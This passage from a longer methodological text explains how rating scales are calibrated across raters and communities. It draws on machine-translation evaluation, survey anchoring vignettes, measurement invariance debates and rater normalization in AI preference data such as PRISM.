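Translation researchers have applied the simplest form of linking on a large scale. People who rate Hindi translations see entirely different sentences from people who rate Bulgarian ones, so their raw scores can't show which translations are better. In *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) solved this by having every evaluator also rate the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, since all of them knew English. Each pair consisted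 of a machine translation and a human one, and evaluators scored how well the two matched in meaning from 1 to 5, on a scale called XSTS.

The researchers chose calibration pairs that covered a wide range of quality and whose scores earlier evaluators had agreed on. If the agreed average was 3.0 and an evaluator averaged 3.2 on these pairs, they subtracted 0.2 from all that evaluator's other scores. To correct a whole language, they took the median score for each calibration pair, averaged the medians, and shifted the language's scores by the difference from the agreed average.

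Some of the shifts were large enough to change the rankings. For translations into English, these were four of the 14 languages:

| Language | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 | 4.64 |
| Portuguese | 4.61 | 4.65 |
| Arabic | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 | 4.19 |

After calibration, Hindi fell from first place to third, and Bulgarian rose from tenth to seventh. Licht and colleagues had no true scores to check against. They had expected Portuguese to do well because it is close to English and they had plenty of training data, and it moved from fifth place to second. Calibration also raised the correlation with BLEU, an automatic measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one, from 0.897 to 0.946 for translations into English and from 0.711 to 0.772 for translations out of it. The researchers acknowledge that BLEU is a crude standard, so the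 higher correlation is only moderate evidence that calibration helped.

They also tried adding a second fixed point by assuming that professional human translations are equally good in every language. This let them correct the spread as well as the offset, but the correlations were slightly lower than with the calibration set alone. That fits the results from Netflix and PRISM, where most of the gain came from correcting offsets, though the assumption about human translations may also be wrong.

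A constant shift distorts scores at the ends of the scale. After Hindi's correction, a translation that every evaluator considers perfect can score only 4.70, while a perfect Bulgarian one scores 5.49. The researchers also acknowledge that comparing two English sentences is a different task from comparing a sentence with its translation, and they assume that evaluators apply the same standards to both. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes Meta's project to translate about 200 languages, also reports using XSTS and a common calibration set.

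### When annotators barely agree on the shared items

Knowles had suggested that annotators score a shared calibration set at WMT, the translation competition where z-scores let one system affect another's rank. In 2022, the organizers collected such scores for six language pairs. For each pair, 8 to 17 annotators scored the same set of up to 100 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, Knowles and Lo (2024) used these scores to study how differently people rate identical translations.

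One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52, although most of the others gave some below 25. Linking can correct that kind of difference with a shift and a stretch. But another annotator put almost every score near 33, 67 or 100, which were marked points on the slider, while others used more than 40 different values. A shift and a stretch preserve the shape of a distribution, so they can't make that annotator's scores resemble the others'.

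An even more extreme annotator gave only scores from 83 to 87. Their standard deviation is about 0.8, so z-scoring would turn a one-point difference, perhaps six pixels on the screen, into 1.3 standard deviations. This happens even when the mean and standard deviation come from shared items.

Annotators also often disagreed about which translations were better. The rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.69, with a median of 0.25. The median was 0.48 for English–Czech and only 0.14 for English–Chinese. The linking formula produces a conversion for any two annotators, even if their scores are uncorrelated, so an analyst should check the correlation first. Averaging over a community's members reduces the noise, so a community's average may be easier to link than one person's scores. Knowles and Lo point out that some disagreements are legitimate,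 such as those between speakers of different dialects, so excluding annotators who disagree with the rest is risky.

The calibration set was still better than calculating z-scores separately for each batch of sentences, as WMT sometimes does. In the worst cases, calculating them by batch reordered an annotator's own scores so much that the rank correlation between the raw scores and the z-scores fell to 0.76. Using each annotator's mean and standard deviation from the calibration set avoids this reordering, and it also stops annotators who happened to get better translations from looking lenient.

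A calibration set takes up a larger share of annotators' work when they score few other items. The median English–Japanese annotator scored 800 sentences besides the 100 shared ones, which made up 11 percent of the total. The median English–Chinese annotator scored 3,600 others, so the shared sentences made up less than 3 percent.

### Distortions of any shape

All the linking methods so far assume that one person's scale is a linear function of another's. Wang and Shah asked what can be learned if reviewers may instead distort the scale in any way that preserves order. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score a different paper, so there are no shared items.

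Always picking the paper with the higher score can be no better than guessing. If one reviewer scores from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, the second reviewer's paper always wins, and random assignment makes that the better paper half the time. The randomized rule described earlier avoids this failure by picking the higher-scoring paper with this probability:

probability = (1 + w(gap)) / 2

Here w is any function that rises with the gap between the scores and stays between 0 and 1, such as gap / (1 + gap).

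Wang and Shah proved that comparing means, medians or counts of pairwise wins is not guaranteed to beat guessing, however many reviewers there are. For example, if many reviewers each score one of two website designs, and one of them adds a huge number to every score they give, the design that reviewer scored will always have the higher mean. Pairing up the scores, applying the randomized rule to each pair and taking a majority vote is guaranteed to beat guessing.

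They also proved that when each reviewer scores two items and every true ranking is equally likely, a method that uses the scores can beat every method that uses only each reviewer's ranking. Converting scores to ranks therefore discards useful information, even if nothing is known about how reviewers distort the scale.

The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy if reviewers are well calibrated. Picking the higher score would then always be right, but in Wang and Shah's simulation the randomized rule was right only a little over 60 percent of the time. When one reviewer was biased by the full length of the scale, the randomized rule was right about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for picking the higher score.

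Shared items provide much stronger evidence. If a forum scores a new answer between two shared items, and noise is small, the answer's value is between theirs, however the forum stretches or compresses its scale. With enough shared items, an analyst can find the answer's approximate position on another forum's scale without assuming that the two scales have a linear relationship.

### The same picture posted twice

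Using the same item in two communities doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, studied 16,736 images that people had posted repeatedly on Reddit, in 132,307 posts across 867 subreddits. To correct for differences in activity, they divided each post's score by the average for its subreddit at that hour of the day.

On average, an image did worse each time someone reposted it, especially in a subreddit that had already seen it, though this penalty faded with time. An image that had succeeded in a large subreddit such as pics was unlikely to do well in a smaller one, probably because many readers had already seen it. An image that first succeeded in a small subreddit could still find a new audience in a large one.

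Titles also affected the scores. Reddit users posted one picture of Abraham Lincoln and a bear 25 times. Four of those posts used some version of the title "'Merica!", and only one of the four succeeded. A model based on the image, the subreddit and the history of earlier posts explained 53 percent of the variation in ratings among randomly withheld posts, and adding features of the title raised this to 62 percent. Lakkaraju and colleagues then posted 85 images twice each, once with a title their model predicted would do well and once with one it didn't. Posts with the first kind of title earned 10,959 points in total and the others 3,438, though the two posts of each image went to different subreddits, which may explain part of the gap.

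An analyst who links subreddits through reposted images could easily mistake these effects for rating habits. If images usually reach a small subreddit after they have succeeded in a large one, the small subreddit's readers will look like harsh raters because they are tired of images they have already seen. The analyst would reduce this problem by comparing posts that have the same title and appeared at about the same time, or by using equal numbers of images reposted from the large subreddit to the small one and from the small one to the large one.

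### Communities that value the anchors differently

Linking also requires both communities to value the shared items equally. If they don't, the average difference between their scores for the anchors is:

average difference = (a_1 − a_2) + b·(average of v_1i − v_2i)

The second term is a difference in norms, and linking would subtract it from the scores of every other item along with the difference in offset. Suppose two forums use the scale identically, but one dislikes jokes. If most of the anchors are jokes, that forum will look harsh, and the correction will wrongly raise its scores for everything else, including answers that both forums rate the same.

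In the original example with two forums, both forums rated all three answers, but those answers make poor anchors. Mean-and-spread linking would convert the large forum's 9 percent approval for the funny answer to 31 percent on the small forum's scale, but only 5 percent of the small forum's readers approved of it. The correlation between the two forums' rates is −0.99, a clear sign that their readers want different things from these answers.

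Better anchors would be items that both forums have reason to judge alike, such as obvious spam and plainly correct answers to factual questions. An analyst can check the anchors by estimating the offset from each one separately. If one gives a very different offset from the rest, the communities probably disagree about that item. Examiners make a similar check when they drop a repeated question that has become unusually easy for one year's pupils, perhaps because it leaked.

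This check can't detect a disagreement that affects every anchor equally. If one community truly likes all the anchors one point less than another does, its scores look the same as if it only rated one point more harshly. Adding more anchors of the same kind won't help. Survey researchers try to reduce this risk by writing their own shared items, called anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people.

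## How survey researchers calibrate answers across countries

Survey researchers rarely have natural anchor items, because people usually rate their own health, character or lives, so no two respondents rate the same thing. If people in one country report more illness than people in another, they may be sicker, or they may be quicker to call themselves ill. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state, but also report the most illness. In Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, people report some of the least. Americans report even higher rates than Keralans for the same illnesses. Taken at face value, these answers would make Bihar the healthiest of the three.

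### Agreeing, extreme and middling answers

A response style is a tendency to choose certain answers whatever the question. Some people agree with most statements, even with both "I am tidy" and "I am untidy". Researchers call this acquiescence. Others favour the ends or the middle of the scale.

If all the statements point in the same direction, acquiescence works like an offset. Extreme responding widens the spread of answers, but it can also move averages. Suppose that in each of two countries, 80 percent of people consider themselves organized and 20 percent don't. If people in the first country answer 4 or 2 on a five-point scale, and people in the second answer 5 or 1, the averages are 3.6 and 4.2. With an even split, both countries would average 3. If only 20 percent considered themselves organized, the second country would have the lower average, 1.8 against 2.4, so no single constant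 corrects all three cases.

Measuring extreme responding from people's ratings of themselves is risky, because someone who answers 5 may really be extremely organized. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, avoided this problem by having nearly 3,000 students rate the same 30 fictional people. They calculated how often each student's non-neutral answers were at either end of the five-point scale. The sample a student belonged to explained 8.2 percent of the variation in extreme responding and 5.7 percent of the variation in neutral responding.

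Students in Hong Kong, South Korea, Germany and Japan chose the ends of the scale least often, with Hong Kong the lowest. Students in several African countries, Malaysia, the Philippines, Poland and the Chinese city of Changchun chose them most often, with Changchun the highest. A single figure for China would therefore have described neither Hong Kong nor Changchun. Mõttus and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which Greeks gave the most extreme answers among six European nationalities, and American students gave more extreme answers than Japanese and Chinese students.

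### People who compare themselves with their neighbours

People may also judge themselves against those around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. Someone who is usually ten minutes late may feel punctual in one country and unreliable in another. If everyone compared themselves only with people in their own country, every country would have about the same average, however much the countries differed.

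*Comparability of Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 21 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known evidence, a 2002 study by Steven Heine and his colleagues. Heine's team asked Canadians who had experience of Japan, and Japanese people who had experience of Canada, how independent they were. The expected difference, with Canadians more independent, appeared only when participants compared themselves with members of the other culture, not when they compared themselves with their own culture or were given no comparison group.

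This fits the reference-group effect, but the participants may have been comparing themselves with a stereotype of the other country. The method also requires people who know both cultures well, and they are seldom typical of either. It would be impractical for a survey of 20 countries.

### Recoding an answer by its place among vignettes

King and colleagues' solution was to have everyone rate the same fictional people. Respondents first rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate people described in short vignettes. To measure political efficacy, or how much influence people feel they have over their government, the researchers asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to deal with the issues they cared about. Answers ran from 1 for "no say at all" to 5 for "unlimited say".

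The researchers asked the same question about five people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison, at the top, has neighbours who are backing an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks set to win. Jane, in the middle, has a party on her side but thinks it is sure to lose. Moses, at the bottom, can't vote, believes nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

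In the simplest version of the method, the researcher replaces each self-rating with its place among the respondent's own vignette ratings. With these three vignettes, there are seven possible places:

1. below Moses
2. equal to Moses
3. between Moses and Jane
4. equal to Jane
5. between Jane and Alison
6. equal to Alison
7. above Alison

Suppose two respondents give these ratings:

| Person rated | First respondent | Second respondent |
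|---|---|---|
| Self | 4 | 3 |
| Moses | 2 | 1 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Alison | 5 | 4 |
| **Recoded self-rating** | **4 (equal to Jane)** | **5 (between Jane and Alison)** |

The first respondent reports "a lot of say" and the second only "some say", but the recoding reverses their order because the second respondent rates each fictional person lower than the first does and places herself above Jane.

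In general, J vignettes produce 2J + 1 places. The method uses only order, so it works under any distortion of the scale, as long as the vignettes and the self-rating stay in the right order. It loses information when a respondent gives two vignettes the same rating. If someone gives herself, Moses and Jane each a rating of 2, her place could be 2, 3 or 4, so the researcher has to record a range.

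### China and Mexico

King and colleagues tried the method in 2002 on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican states. Mexicans had recently voted out their long-governing party in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans did. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses, and after the recoding the Mexicans ranked higher.

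The researchers also built a statistical model that doesn't need every respondent to rate the vignettes. In the model, people perceive their own level of influence with some random error, then choose an answer according to thresholds, such as the level at which "no say" becomes "little say". These thresholds can vary by country, age, sex and education. Because each vignette describes the same level of influence to everyone, systematic differences in how people rate it reveal differences in their thresholds.

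Without the vignettes, a standard model estimated Chinese respondents' influence at 0.67 standard deviations above that of Mexicans of the same age, sex and education (standard error 0.08). With the vignettes, the estimate was 0.36 below (standard error 0.09). The Chinese threshold between "no say" and "little say" was 1.06 standard deviations lower than the Mexican one, so Chinese respondents needed less influence to answer "little say". A threshold difference of that size would make a group with 0.36 less influence appear to have about 0.7 more, which is close to the uncorrected estimate.

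### Two assumptions and an eye test

The correction is valid only under two assumptions. One is response consistency, which means that people use the scale the same way for the fictional people as for themselves. Someone who feels inferior to the people in the vignettes might demand more of herself before claiming "a lot of say", and the correction would then place her too low. If Chinese respondents had exaggerated their own influence out of caution but rated Moses frankly, the correction would have placed them too high, and the true gap between the countries would be even larger than the corrected one.

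Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way, apart from random error. This would fail if some readers thought Imelda, a character collecting signatures for a petition, had influence through elections and others thought it came from personal connections. While preparing questions about health, King and colleagues considered describing someone who could run 20 kilometres. Some people they interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

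The Chinese and Mexican data offer some support for equivalence. The model did not constrain the order of the five vignettes, and the estimated order matched the one the researchers had intended. But the main reason for believing the corrected result was that it agreed with what the researchers already thought about the two countries.

An eye test provided a better check. King and colleagues asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road. A random half also rated vignettes about other people's sight, and a random half read an eye chart. On the chart, the average Chinese respondent could see at 6 metres what someone with normal vision can see at 10.8 metres. The figure for Slovakia was 8.0 metres. The uncorrected self-ratings were practically the same in both countries, but after correction with the vignettes, the Chinese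 respondents' sight was 0.46 standard deviations worse.

This supports both assumptions for eyesight, which most people understand similarly. The evidence is weaker for happiness or political influence, which have no objective test like an eye chart. The economist Angus Deaton and others have objected that respondents may differ in how much they sympathize with the person in a vignette, or may fill in missing details from their own lives. For example, if wealthier respondents imagine that the person has savings, they will rate that person's situation higher, and researchers will mistake this for leniency.

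### Conscientiousness in 21 countries

Vignettes don't always overturn a surprising result. In personality surveys, people in poorer countries with shorter life expectancies tend to describe themselves as more conscientious, although within a country, conscientious people usually live longer and have more successful careers. Many psychologists suspected that the reference-group effect caused this pattern. Mõttus and colleagues tested this with the 30 fictional people described earlier, whose descriptions covered six aspects of conscientiousness, such as self-discipline and dutifulness.

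Students in different countries ranked the fictional people's conscientiousness in much the same order. The median correlation between two samples' rankings was 0.93, which is good evidence for vignette equivalence in order. The samples also differed little in how harshly they rated the vignettes. Which sample a student belonged to typically explained 4 percent of the variation in ratings of a vignette, compared with 9 percent for self-ratings. If local standards had produced all the differences between samples in self-ratings, the vignette ratings should have differed between samples at least as much.

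Samples with high self-ratings also did not consistently rate the fictional people highly. Only six of the 30 correlations between the two were statistically significant, and three of those were negative. The researchers recoded the self-ratings using three vignettes for each aspect, and the median correlation between the samples' old and new rankings was 0.86. Most samples moved about two places, though Estonia rose ten for dutifulness and Hong Kong fell ten for self-discipline. Samples from richer countries with longer life expectancy still tended to rank lower.

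Mõttus and colleagues concluded that local standards had little effect on conscientiousness scores. They acknowledged that some of their vignettes may have been too abstract to bring out local standards, because a concrete act can mean very different things in 21 countries. One unusually specific vignette did show the pattern expected from the reference-group effect, with a correlation of 0.47 between its ratings and self-ratings. The participants were also all students, and universities in some countries select more strictly for conscientiousness than in others.

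The researchers also raise the possibility that the rankings are right and psychologists' expectations are wrong. A trait that helps a person succeed within a country does not necessarily make the country rich, and wealth might make people less disciplined.

### Grey circles and life satisfaction

Vignettes were designed for scales with a few labelled answers. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for sliders that run from 0 to 100, using calibration questions that should have the same true answer for everyone. Some of these questions are vignettes, but others ask people to judge something they can see, such as how dark a grey circle is. Respondents can judge a circle without filling in a backstory or feeling sympathy, as they might with a vignette.

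The method treats each person's answers as a shifted and stretched version of the average person's. The shift and stretch correspond to the offset and spread in the measurement model. Benjamin and colleagues tested this on 3,358 American workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that it fitted the answers to their calibration questions well once they allowed for random error. People who gave high numbers to the calibration questions also tended to rate their own well-being higher, and people who used more of the slider for those questions used more of it for the well-being questions.

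The economists estimate that about three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale appeared whatever the question, while the rest was specific to the topic. Grey circles can therefore correct only part of someone's habit of rating life satisfaction. Vignettes about life satisfaction could capture the rest, but would bring back the problems Deaton described. Nearly 90 percent of the variation in people's stretches persisted over a median gap of seven weeks, but only about half of the variation in their shifts did, so a correction for leniency may go out of date sooner than one for spread.

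People's use of the scale also differed more in some parts of the scale than in others. Many demographic groups gave nearly the same average on calibration questions that averaged near 70, but their averages diverged on questions near 55, as happens when groups stretch the scale by different amounts around a point near 70. This also explains why the correction changed several of the results for anxiety but hardly changed how life satisfaction related to demographics, since life satisfaction answers averaged near the point where the groups agreed.

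To check the method against facts, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate their height and weight on the slider and to report them in ordinary units. The correction brought the two sets of answers closer together. Removing random error and differences in scale use also cut the estimated variance of well-being, a measure of inequality, by more than half.

The researchers have since repeated the work with about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. They described the results at a March 2026 event organized by The Unjournal, a group that commissions public reviews of research. According to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), the new survey used three vignettes and three visual questions. After the correction, unemployment still lowered life satisfaction and income still raised it, but the relative size of the two effects changed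 substantially. Economists put a price on unemployment by dividing its effect on life satisfaction by the effect of income, and in the researchers' leading example this price rose fivefold.

In *Comments on*, a set of slides for the same event, Kaiser (2026) describes the correction's effects on individual regression results as modest. Both descriptions can be true, because a small change in a small divisor can change a ratio a lot. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 4 points and doubling someone's income raises it by 2. Offsetting unemployment would then take two doublings of income. If a correction reduced the income effect by only 1.6 points, to 0.4, offsetting unemployment would take ten doublings.

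Kaiser asks whether the results would hold in poorer countries and across cultures, since the evidence so far comes from Americans. He suggests repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. If everyone perceives the questions the same way, as the method assumes, the results should hardly change.

### Three levels of measurement invariance

Most surveys contain no vignettes or calibration questions, so researchers look for signs of trouble in the answers themselves. They usually measure a value or trait with several questions, and model each answer like this:

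answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait increases by one unit, and the intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Each question has its own loading and intercept, so this is the measurement model again, with an offset and a spread for each question. A set of questions has measurement invariance if these numbers are the same in every country. Researchers distinguish three levels:

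| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which trait | The structure of the trait |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within countries, and how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Country averages |

Celsius and kelvin illustrate the difference between the last two levels. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both scales, so a scientist can compare changes without converting them. But 20 kelvin is much colder than 20 degrees Celsius, because the scales have different zeros. Similarly, if two countries have metric but not scalar invariance, a researcher can ask whether education is associated with more trust in both, but can't tell from their averages which one is more trusting.

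To test for invariance, researchers usually fit a model that allows the loadings and intercepts to vary by country. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check after each step whether the model fits much worse. If a question has been badly translated in one country, its intercept there will probably differ from its intercept elsewhere, and the test will detect the difference.

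A rating habit that affects every question can escape the test. Suppose people in one country answer as if they had d more of a trait than they really do. Each of their answers is then:

intercept + loading × (trait + d) + noise

These answers look the same as they would if the country's people really had d more of the trait. The loadings and intercepts match those everywhere else, so the questions pass at the scalar level, and the researcher compares averages that are wrong by d. Mõttus and colleagues make this point about the reference-group effect, which might make people more lenient about every aspect of conscientiousness. Vignettes can reveal such a habit because the fictional people provide a standard outside the self-ratings.

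Van de Vijver's *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* distinguishes bias in single items, bias in the whole instrument, and bias in the construct, where the trait itself means different things in different cultures. Invariance tests are best at finding biased items. They can also show that a construct has a different structure in some countries, but they may miss a response style that affects the whole questionnaire.

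### Welzel and Meuleman on non-invariance

Large international surveys often fail these tests at the scalar level, and researchers disagree about what that means. Christian Welzel, a political scientist who studies cultural values, argues that the tests lead scholars to discard good measures. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to a critic, he objected to making "internal coherence" the main standard of quality because he thought it led scholars to reject measures that are strongly related to the things they ought to predict.

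In *Non-invariance?* (2023, first published online in 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues added a mathematical argument that the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends is a main source of non-invariance. When countries have different averages, this arithmetic changes how their answers can vary together, even if everyone understands the questions the same way.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a country whose answers average 3 can have a standard deviation as high as 2, but one whose answers average 4.9 can't exceed 0.62, because nearly everyone must have answered 5. Averages also limit correlations. If half of a country agrees with each of two yes-or-no statements, the correlation between them can be as high as 1. If 95 percent of another country agrees with the first and 50 percent with the second, the correlation can't exceed 0.23, even if everyone who rejects the first also rejects the second.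 The two countries could easily fail an invariance test even if people in both understood the statements the same way.

In 2022, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues replied in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that several of Welzel's key arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong. The two groups disagree partly about what a value score is. In a reflective measure, an underlying trait causes the answers, so the answers should be correlated. A formative measure combines parts that researchers choose to define a concept, as an index of living standards combines income, housing and schooling, and those parts needn't be correlated. Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative, which makes weak correlations between the questions less of a problem. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's group doesn't give enough theoretical justification for this choice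 or discuss how much harder it makes validating a measure.

The limits on correlation also depend partly on the statistical model. A model with thresholds, like King and colleagues', treats answers as categories and can account for many people choosing the top one. A ceiling makes countries harder to compare even if it has nothing to do with culture. If nearly everyone in two countries answers 5, the averages will be almost equal, however much the people who chose 5 differ.

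Another commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, addresses Welzel's preferred test, whether a measure correlates with other things as theory predicts. Ype Poortinga and his co-authors agree that researchers can mislead themselves by applying invariance tests narrowly to unsuitable data, but they warn that bias can also produce the correlations a theory predicts. They support this with simulations, research on response styles and data from the World Values Survey.

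Students in poorer countries chose the ends of the scale more often. If most people everywhere answer on the positive side of the midpoint, this extreme responding raises the averages of poorer countries. The averages could then correlate with wealth as expected even if the value being surveyed didn't vary with wealth. The eye test is more convincing than such a correlation because it measures the same thing as the survey question and doesn't depend on anyone's rating habits.

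Welzel and two colleagues answered both sets of critics in *Against the Mainstream*, where they defended their mathematical proof and mainly criticized the standard version of the test. They have a good case that failing the test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. But researchers still need evidence that averages mean the same thing before comparing them, and neither passing the test nor a plausible correlation with wealth is enough.

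### Different corrections, different rankings

Many researchers instead standardize the answers, which is a form of local normalization. Fischer (2004), in *Standardization to Account for Cross-Cultural Response Bias*, classifies these methods by what they use to adjust the answers, such as the mean or the standard deviation, and by whether that comes from an individual, a group or a whole culture. Fischer reviewed research published in one cross-cultural psychology journal from 1970 to 2002 and found that standardization became more common in the 1990s.

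Subtracting each country's mean rating limits which comparisons researchers can still make. Suppose people in one country rate the importance of obedience at 4.5 and creativity at 4.1, and people in another rate them at 3.6 and 3.8. After the subtraction, the scores are +0.2 and −0.2 in the first country and −0.1 and +0.1 in the second. A researcher can still see that people in the first country rate obedience above creativity and people in the second do the opposite. But the researcher can no longer see that the first country rated both values higher, whether because of a rating habit or a real difference.

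Mõttus and colleagues used the same vignettes to correct the conscientiousness data in two ways, and their results show how much the choice of correction can matter. Besides recoding the self-ratings, they used regression to remove the part associated with extreme or neutral responding. The regression barely changed individuals' scores, which had a correlation of 0.98 before and after. For the samples' averages, the correlation was only 0.68. Hong Kong rose 11 places and Germany 8, while Malaysia and Changchun fell 7. Individual differences mostly cancel out in an average, but a response style shared by a whole sample doesn't, so a habit too small to matter for one person can change how countries rank.

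The regression also weakened the puzzling negative correlation between conscientiousness and wealth. The correlation with income per person went from −0.71 to −0.33, and the correlation with life expectancy went from −0.65 to −0.26. Recoding had left both correlations negative and only somewhat weaker for some aspects of the trait.

These results are hard to reconcile. Recoding may not fully remove extreme responding, even though exaggerating every rating should preserve their order. With only five possible answers, an extreme responder may give both herself and the most conscientious vignette character a 5, and that tie places her too high. The regression can remove too much, because extreme responding was more common in poorer countries, and removing everything associated with it also removes part of any real difference between poor and rich countries. The weaker correlation with wealth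 therefore doesn't prove that the regression produced better scores.

One argument for leaving response styles uncorrected is that they are part of how people in a culture communicate. A strong answer is considered polite or sincere in some places, while a moderate one is in others. Mõttus and colleagues suggest that dialectical thinking, a tendency to accept contradictions and look for a middle way, may help explain why East Asian students avoided the ends of the scale. Someone who thinks people are usually both careful and careless, depending on the day, expresses that opinion accurately by choosing the middle, and moving the answer toward an end of the scale would misreport it. Vignettes can't show whether this is happening, because someone with that view will also give the fictional people moderate ratings.

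## Telling a rating habit from a difference in values

Researchers who collect ratings of AI systems rarely have vignettes, so they have even less evidence than survey researchers about why one person scores lower than another. Kirk and colleagues set out the problem in an appendix to PRISM. They imagine two people who both prefer the first of two replies. Rater A scores the replies 75 and 70, and rater B scores them 20 and 5. The same pattern continues through all their conversations, with A the optimist and B the pessimist. (The published example gives B's scores as 5 and 20, which would mean that B prefers the second reply, so they are swapped here.)

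B may just use the slider differently. If so, z-scores are the right correction, and both raters' scores become +1 and −1. But B may instead come from a community with different preferences that all the models serve badly. B's low scores would then be accurate, and normalizing them would "flatten this signal". Kirk and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations.

The choice made little or no difference to their ranking of 21 models. The rankings from raw and normalized scores had a Kendall's τ of 1.0, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree about every pair and −1 means they disagree about every pair. Because that figure is rounded, up to five of the 210 pairs could still have swapped places. This agreement doesn't favour either explanation of B's scores, because PRISM's software picked four models at random for each opening prompt. No model got more than its share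 of harsh raters, and someone like B lowered every model's average by about the same amount.

Normalization would matter a great deal if a developer used the same ratings to find out which groups the models serve badly. Z-scoring each person's ratings gives everyone an average of zero, so all groups would appear equally satisfied. Kirk and colleagues also measured how often people chose a model when it was on offer. This measure doesn't depend on how people use the slider, but it can't be used to identify a badly served group either, because someone who gets four bad replies still has to choose one.

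### Identical replies, different scores

When two people score the same reply to the same prompt differently, the gap can't be due to one of them getting a worse reply. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in PRISM where different people scored the same reply to the same prompt, and the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. In another 44 cases, the same person scored identical replies, usually from two closely related models. Those scores were only 5.8 points apart on average, with a median of 1, so careless use of the slider explains little of the gap between people.

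The comparison probably exaggerates how consistent people are. The identical replies usually appeared together in one conversation, so a rater could notice and give them the same score. Some replies rated by different people also had as many as eight raters, and the gap between the highest and lowest score tends to grow with the number of raters.

The 35.4-point gap could come from rating habits or from different opinions of the same reply, and the examples suggest both. Eight people typed "hello", got the same offer of help, and scored it anywhere from 21 to 100, a spread that is hard to attribute to different values. But when three people asked whether God exists and a model answered "yes", they gave it 71, 17 and 17. The two low scorers may be harsh raters, or they may have disliked the answer. Their scores for a greeting would help show which, so greetings might make useful anchor items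 if everyone rated them.

PEBS, which fits a line to each rater's scores, also doesn't show whether differences between PRISM's raters come from rating habits or values, because it counts any dissatisfaction that the shared reward model fails to predict as part of the rater's offset.

### Order, level and spread

The way two communities' ratings differ narrows down the possible explanations.

If one community scores answer X above answer Y and the other scores Y above X, a difference in offset or spread cannot explain the reversal. An analyst should still rule out chance and unequal exposure before concluding that the communities have different values. The reversal may also reflect different circumstances, because an answer about tenants' rights can be correct in one country and wrong in another. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that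 stressful working conditions may also shift annotators' preferences, but they have not yet collected data to test this.

A difference in level is ambiguous unless the analyst has anchor items or an outside standard such as the eye chart.

A difference in the spread of scores may come from a rating habit, indifference, noise or answers that really are similar. PRISM illustrates the effect of similar answers. After the opening turn, participants continued with the model they had scored highest and rated two of its replies at each turn. Average scores rose and the gaps between replies shrank, even though the raters were the same people. If an analyst mistook the narrower gaps for a rating habit and stretched the later scores to match the earlier ones, trivial differences between replies would look important.

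Two further measurements can help explain why a community's scores are close together: having people rate some items twice, and having them rate items of obviously different quality, such as spam and a correct answer.

| Repeat ratings of the same items | Gap between spam and a correct answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree closely | Small | The community uses a narrow part of the scale |
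| Agree closely | Large | The ordinary items are similar, or the community cares little about the differences |
| Vary as much as ratings of different items | Large | Noise hides any preference among the ordinary items |

Kirk and colleagues used their repeated ratings in a similar way. Because people's scores for identical replies differed by about 6 points on average, they recommend treating two replies as tied if their scores are within 5 to 10 points of each other.

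### Swait and Louviere's test

Researchers who study how people choose among products or services have a formal test of whether two groups have the same preferences apart from scale. Swait and Louviere proposed it in 1993. The underlying model is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each option's score built from its features:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(V_A − V_B))

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the option, such as whether an answer cites sources, and its β is the weight people give that feature. The scale, α, measures how closely people's choices follow those weights. With a high α they nearly always choose the option with the higher V, and with an α near zero they choose almost at random. Doubling α and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices therefore reveal only the products αβ, as Hess and Rose explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity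 be separated in random coefficients models?*

Here are invented products for three forums. The percentages show how often each forum would choose an answer with the feature over an otherwise identical one.

| Feature | Forum 1 | Forum 2 | Forum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites sources | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Is funny | 1.0 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| Is short | 0.5 (62%) | 0.25 (56%) | 0.25 (56%) |

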